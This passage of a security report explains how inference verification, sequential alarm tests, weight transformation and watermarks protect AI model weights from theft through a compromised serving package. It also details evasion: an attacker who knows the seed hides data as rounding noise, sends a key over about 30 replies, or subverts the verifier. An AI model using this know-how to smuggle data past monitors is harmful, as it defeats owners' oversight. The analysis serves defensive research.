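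Other developers have disclosed less. OpenAI listed egress controls among its protections for model weights in June 2025 but did not describe them. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's security levels rather than to a bandwidth limit. Without a figure for the limit, an outsider can't calculate how long a theft from any of these companies would take.

### Recomputing replies on a second server

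A server that can send only replies can still hide data in them. Rinberg and colleagues' inference verification method checks for hidden data by recomputing a random sample of replies on a separate, trusted server.

It relies on the seed, a number that determines all of a program's "random" choices. To choose a token, vLLM in effect adds a random number *g* to each token's score and picks the highest total:

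chosen token = the *i* with the largest z_i / T + g_i

As before, *z* is the model's score and *T* is the temperature. With the right distribution for *g*, this gives each token the same probability as the sampling formula in the first section. The seed fixes every *g*, so a server with the same model, question and seed should choose the same tokens. If a malicious package replaces some tokens to carry data, the verifier finds tokens that the seed would not have produced.

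The verifier reads the question and the actual reply in a single parallel pass, gets the scores at every position and checks each token separately. It doesn't write its own reply, because one different token would change everything after it. The parallel pass is also several times faster than generating the reply.

The owner doesn't have to check every reply either. If a share *p* of replies carries hidden data, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one is

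1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of replies are altered, a random sample of about 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The required sample size doesn't depend on the total number of replies the service sends. The verifier still has to recognise the altered reply, and unaltered replies also contain mismatches.

### Why honest replies don't match exactly

Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the result. With about seven significant digits, (−10⁸ + 10⁸) + 1 gives 1, but −10⁸ + (10⁸ + 1) gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

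Rinberg and colleagues sent the same question and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times. The replies split between different next tokens at about 5 per cent of the points they recorded. When they ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with vLLM on their own machine, the replies split at only 0.2 per cent of the points.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often honest replies fail the verifier's check. Between 0.4 and 1.75 per cent of tokens differed, depending on the model, so 41 to 87 per cent of replies contained at least one mismatch. An alarm for every mismatch would therefore be useless.

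### The result on Qwen3-30B-A3B

Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely it is that ordinary rounding produced each token, given the seed. They classify a token as safe if this likelihood is high enough. An unlikely token is suspicious if it is among the model's top choices, and dangerous if it is further down the list. They then calculate the most data that an attacker could send using tokens the verifier would accept. A choice among eight tokens, for example, can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

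The tests covered four models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, served with vLLM, on 500 real chatbot prompts. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker was limited to less than 0.5 per cent of the channel. This would make a theft take more than 200 times as long, so one that took two days would take over a year.

The paper is inconsistent about the false-positive rate, which appears both as 10⁻² and as 10⁻² per cent. The second is almost certainly correct. It means that the verifier wrongly flags one honest token in 10,000, whereas the first would mean one in 100. The abstract has "<0.01%", and the follow-up by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues offers an independent check. They applied the same kind of rule to honest replies from Llama-3.2-3B, in 1,000 simulated sequences of 250 replies drawn from a pool of 250. About 1.6 per cent of the sequences contained no flagged token. If *k* replies in the pool had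 one, that share should be

(1 − k/250)²⁵⁰

which is about 1.8 per cent for *k* = 4. Four flagged tokens out of the pool's 52,367 is 0.008 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent would have produced more than 500.

The 200-fold slowdown needs more caution because it assumes that, without verification, the attacker could choose every token freely, at about 16 bits per token. Such replies would be gibberish. Going by the compression results of Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, replies that look natural can hide only about 1.4 bits per token. Verification limits the attacker to half a per cent of 16 bits, or 0.08 bits per token, so it would still slow this more realistic attacker by a factor of about 17. Stealing a compressed 1.8-trillion-parameter model would then take about 24 years instead of 500 days.

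### From suspicious tokens to an alarm

Rinberg and colleagues didn't say how many suspicious or dangerous tokens should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the simplest policy, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. Over 250 replies it flagged 98 to 100 per cent of honest sequences, because a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 tokens adds up over tens of thousands of tokens. It also missed every attack by an attacker who didn't know the seed, because that attacker used only the model's top choices, which the rule classifies as suspicious at worst. On Qwen3-30B-A3B this attack carried about 0.12 bits per token, more than the 0.08 above, so an owner who ignores suspicious tokens can't rely on the 0.5 per cent limit.

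Their alternative adds up weak evidence over many replies. It first measures how often honest replies contain a mismatch that is hard to blame on rounding. The evidence *M* starts at 1, and after each reply the verifier multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where *A* is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if not, *q* is a cautious estimate of the honest rate, and λ is a stake that the verifier sets before looking at the reply. For instance, with *q* = 0.2 and λ = 1, a reply with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 1.8 and a clean reply multiplies it by 0.8. If one reply in five has a mismatch, the average factor is exactly 1, as in a fair bet. If half of them do, the evidence grows by about 20 per cent per reply and passes 200 after 30 replies.

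The alarm goes off at 200. A gambler who starts with 1 coin and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5 per cent) chance of ever reaching 200 coins, and the same bound applies to false alarms. With another 0.5 per cent allowed for a wrong estimate of *q*, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitoring continues. The full method runs seven such tests at once, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch, and averages their evidence.

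The table shows the results for 250 replies. The last column uses the highest data rate tested against an attacker who knows the seed.

| Model | Honest tokens that differ | Replies until alarm, seed unknown (median) | Attacks detected, seed known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0% |

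No honest sequence triggered an alarm. The test caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, but an attacker who knows it can make the altered tokens look like rounding errors. This disguise works best on models with many honest mismatches. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model in Rinberg and colleagues' main result, was the hardest of the four models to protect.

A malicious package in a vLLM worker is normally the stronger kind of attacker, because the worker chooses the tokens and therefore has the seed. The owner could move token selection to another machine, but the machine holding the weights would then have to send scores instead of single token numbers. Sending scores for the 50 best candidates would take perhaps 300 bytes per token instead of 4 bytes, so the owner would have to allow more bandwidth on the link they wanted to restrict.

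Withholding the scores from customers is easier. Both attacks in the test assumed that the receiver also gets the top candidates' scores. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that Anthropic's interface doesn't provide these and that Google is phasing them out for its Gemini 3 models. Without the scores, an attacker would need a different, slower method.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the undetected attack carried at most 0.03 bits per token, which is too slow to steal a large model's weights but fast enough to steal a small secret. A 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, or 30 replies of average length. If the package can read the key that decrypts the weights, and the attacker has already copied the encrypted files from storage, those 30 replies are enough to obtain the weights. An attacker could also steal small add-on files such as LoRA adapters. At 1.3 billion tokens a day, as in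 the earlier estimates, collecting an adapter of 10 to 200 megabytes would take 2 to 40 days.

### What if the verifier runs the same package?

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the verifier is honest, that the logs record every message accurately, and that the attacker can't choose the seed or predict which replies the verifier will check. They also exclude hidden signals outside the text, such as the timing of replies.

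A malicious package could easily break the first assumption. The verifier works best with the same model, software and settings as the main server, and the easiest way to match them is to start both servers from the same image. The package would then run on both. It could make the verifier report a match every time. Even without code aimed at the verifier, it might alter the tokens in the same way on both servers, so the verifier would find nothing unusual. The verifier also holds a second copy of the weights, which the package could try to send out instead.

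Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verifier on a version of the code from before the attacker got in, which works only if the owner knows roughly when that was. They also suggest using simple code on an isolated machine, which is practical because the verifier can be slow. The owner can limit the verifier's output to little more than a yes or no for each reply, so almost no data could be smuggled out through it. A verifier that shared no third-party packages with the serving system would be safer still. But different software rounds numbers differently, which would probably cause more mismatches in legitimate replies and make tampering harder to spot.

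Calibration is a similar weak point. The method from Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues needs 250 replies from a period when the server is known to be clean. If the malicious package was in the image from the start, its behaviour becomes part of the baseline. The owner also has to recalibrate after changing the model, the hardware or the serving software. vLLM has a new release about every two weeks, so recalibration could be frequent, and each time the owner might be measuring a compromised server.

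The remaining drawbacks are moderate. The owner needs extra GPUs to check the sample and has to store customers' questions and answers, which some contracts may forbid. If the verifier works from logs, it finds hidden data only after the reply has left. Holding each reply until the verifier approves it would prevent this, but users would wait longer and the verifier would have to check every reply instead of a sample.

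*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) describes a design that sends all traffic from isolated servers through a device that records tamper-proof commitments to it. The operator must later show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly selected output well. The better the prediction, the less hidden data the output can contain. The design is for parties who distrust each other's hardware, but a model owner who distrusts the serving software has much the same problem.

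### Making the weights harder to steal

The owner can also retrain the model so that its weights compress less well. When Brown and colleagues did this with a small Qwen model, compression became only 3 to 10 per cent harder. If the compressed file grew by the same amount, a 188-day theft would take 6 to 19 days longer.

They also tested periodic transformation, an idea from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. The owner changes the weights every few minutes in a way that leaves the model's answers the same, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. This is possible because some weights matter only in combination. In an attention layer, which relates the tokens of a text to each other, two matrices W_Q and W_K affect the result only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K. For any invertible matrix *O*, the owner can replace them with

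W_Q′ = (O⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q and W_K′ = O W_K

and the product stays the same:

W_Q′ᵀ W_K′ = W_Qᵀ O⁻¹ O W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

That unchanged product is also a weakness, because an attacker can use it to convert every stolen piece to a standard form and then retrain briefly to make the pieces work. When Brown and colleagues tried this on a single layer, it took only tens of training steps. Recovering all the layers at once was much harder, and they did not rebuild a whole model, though they suggest an attacker could go layer by layer. They concluded that the transformation isn't sufficient by itself. Adding noise to the weights raised the attacker's error by nearly 50 per cent, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 6 per cent, and a skilled attacker could filter out such simple noise.

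Long et al., in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, are more optimistic. They study models split among many participants, none of whom should hold all the weights. Transforming the weights every 30 seconds added 3 per cent to response time and 10 per cent to GPU memory use. They judged direct attacks impractical. Repairing a model assembled from stolen parts took at least 60 per cent of the data needed to train one from scratch.

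This result probably doesn't apply to a malicious dependency in a company's own servers. The same package runs in every worker, so it can read all the parts of the model before the next transformation. If it can store a compressed copy on the server, later transformations won't affect that copy. Transformation is more useful against an attacker who can see only a small part of the model at a time.

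### Watermarks

A forensic watermark is a hidden label in the weights that helps the owner trace a stolen copy. The version tested by Brown and colleagues stores 128 bits, enough to record a time and a server. It encodes them with an error-correcting code and spreads them over randomly chosen weights in one layer. Adding the mark takes a tenth of a second on an A100 GPU once the weights and data are loaded. After fine-tuning the marked model on 1.2 million tokens, the researchers could still read the label without errors. They consider watermarking the most attractive of the three changes to the weights because it takes little compute and is fairly robust.

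The watermark takes few resources, but the evidence for its robustness is thin. The researchers did not test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it. They also report no test against their own compression attack, whose repair training used up to a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as the watermark test used.

To trace a theft to one server, the owner has to give every server a different mark and renew it regularly. The verifier then needs the same marked copy as the server, or the small differences between the weights would add to the mismatches. A package that downloads the model from storage would get the stored copy's mark, if it has one, so the owner should mark the stored files too.

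A watermark can't stop or slow a theft. It may deter a competitor who wants to sell access to the model, and it could help investigators if the weights appear online. If a state keeps the stolen model on its own computers, the owner would have no stolen copy to examine.
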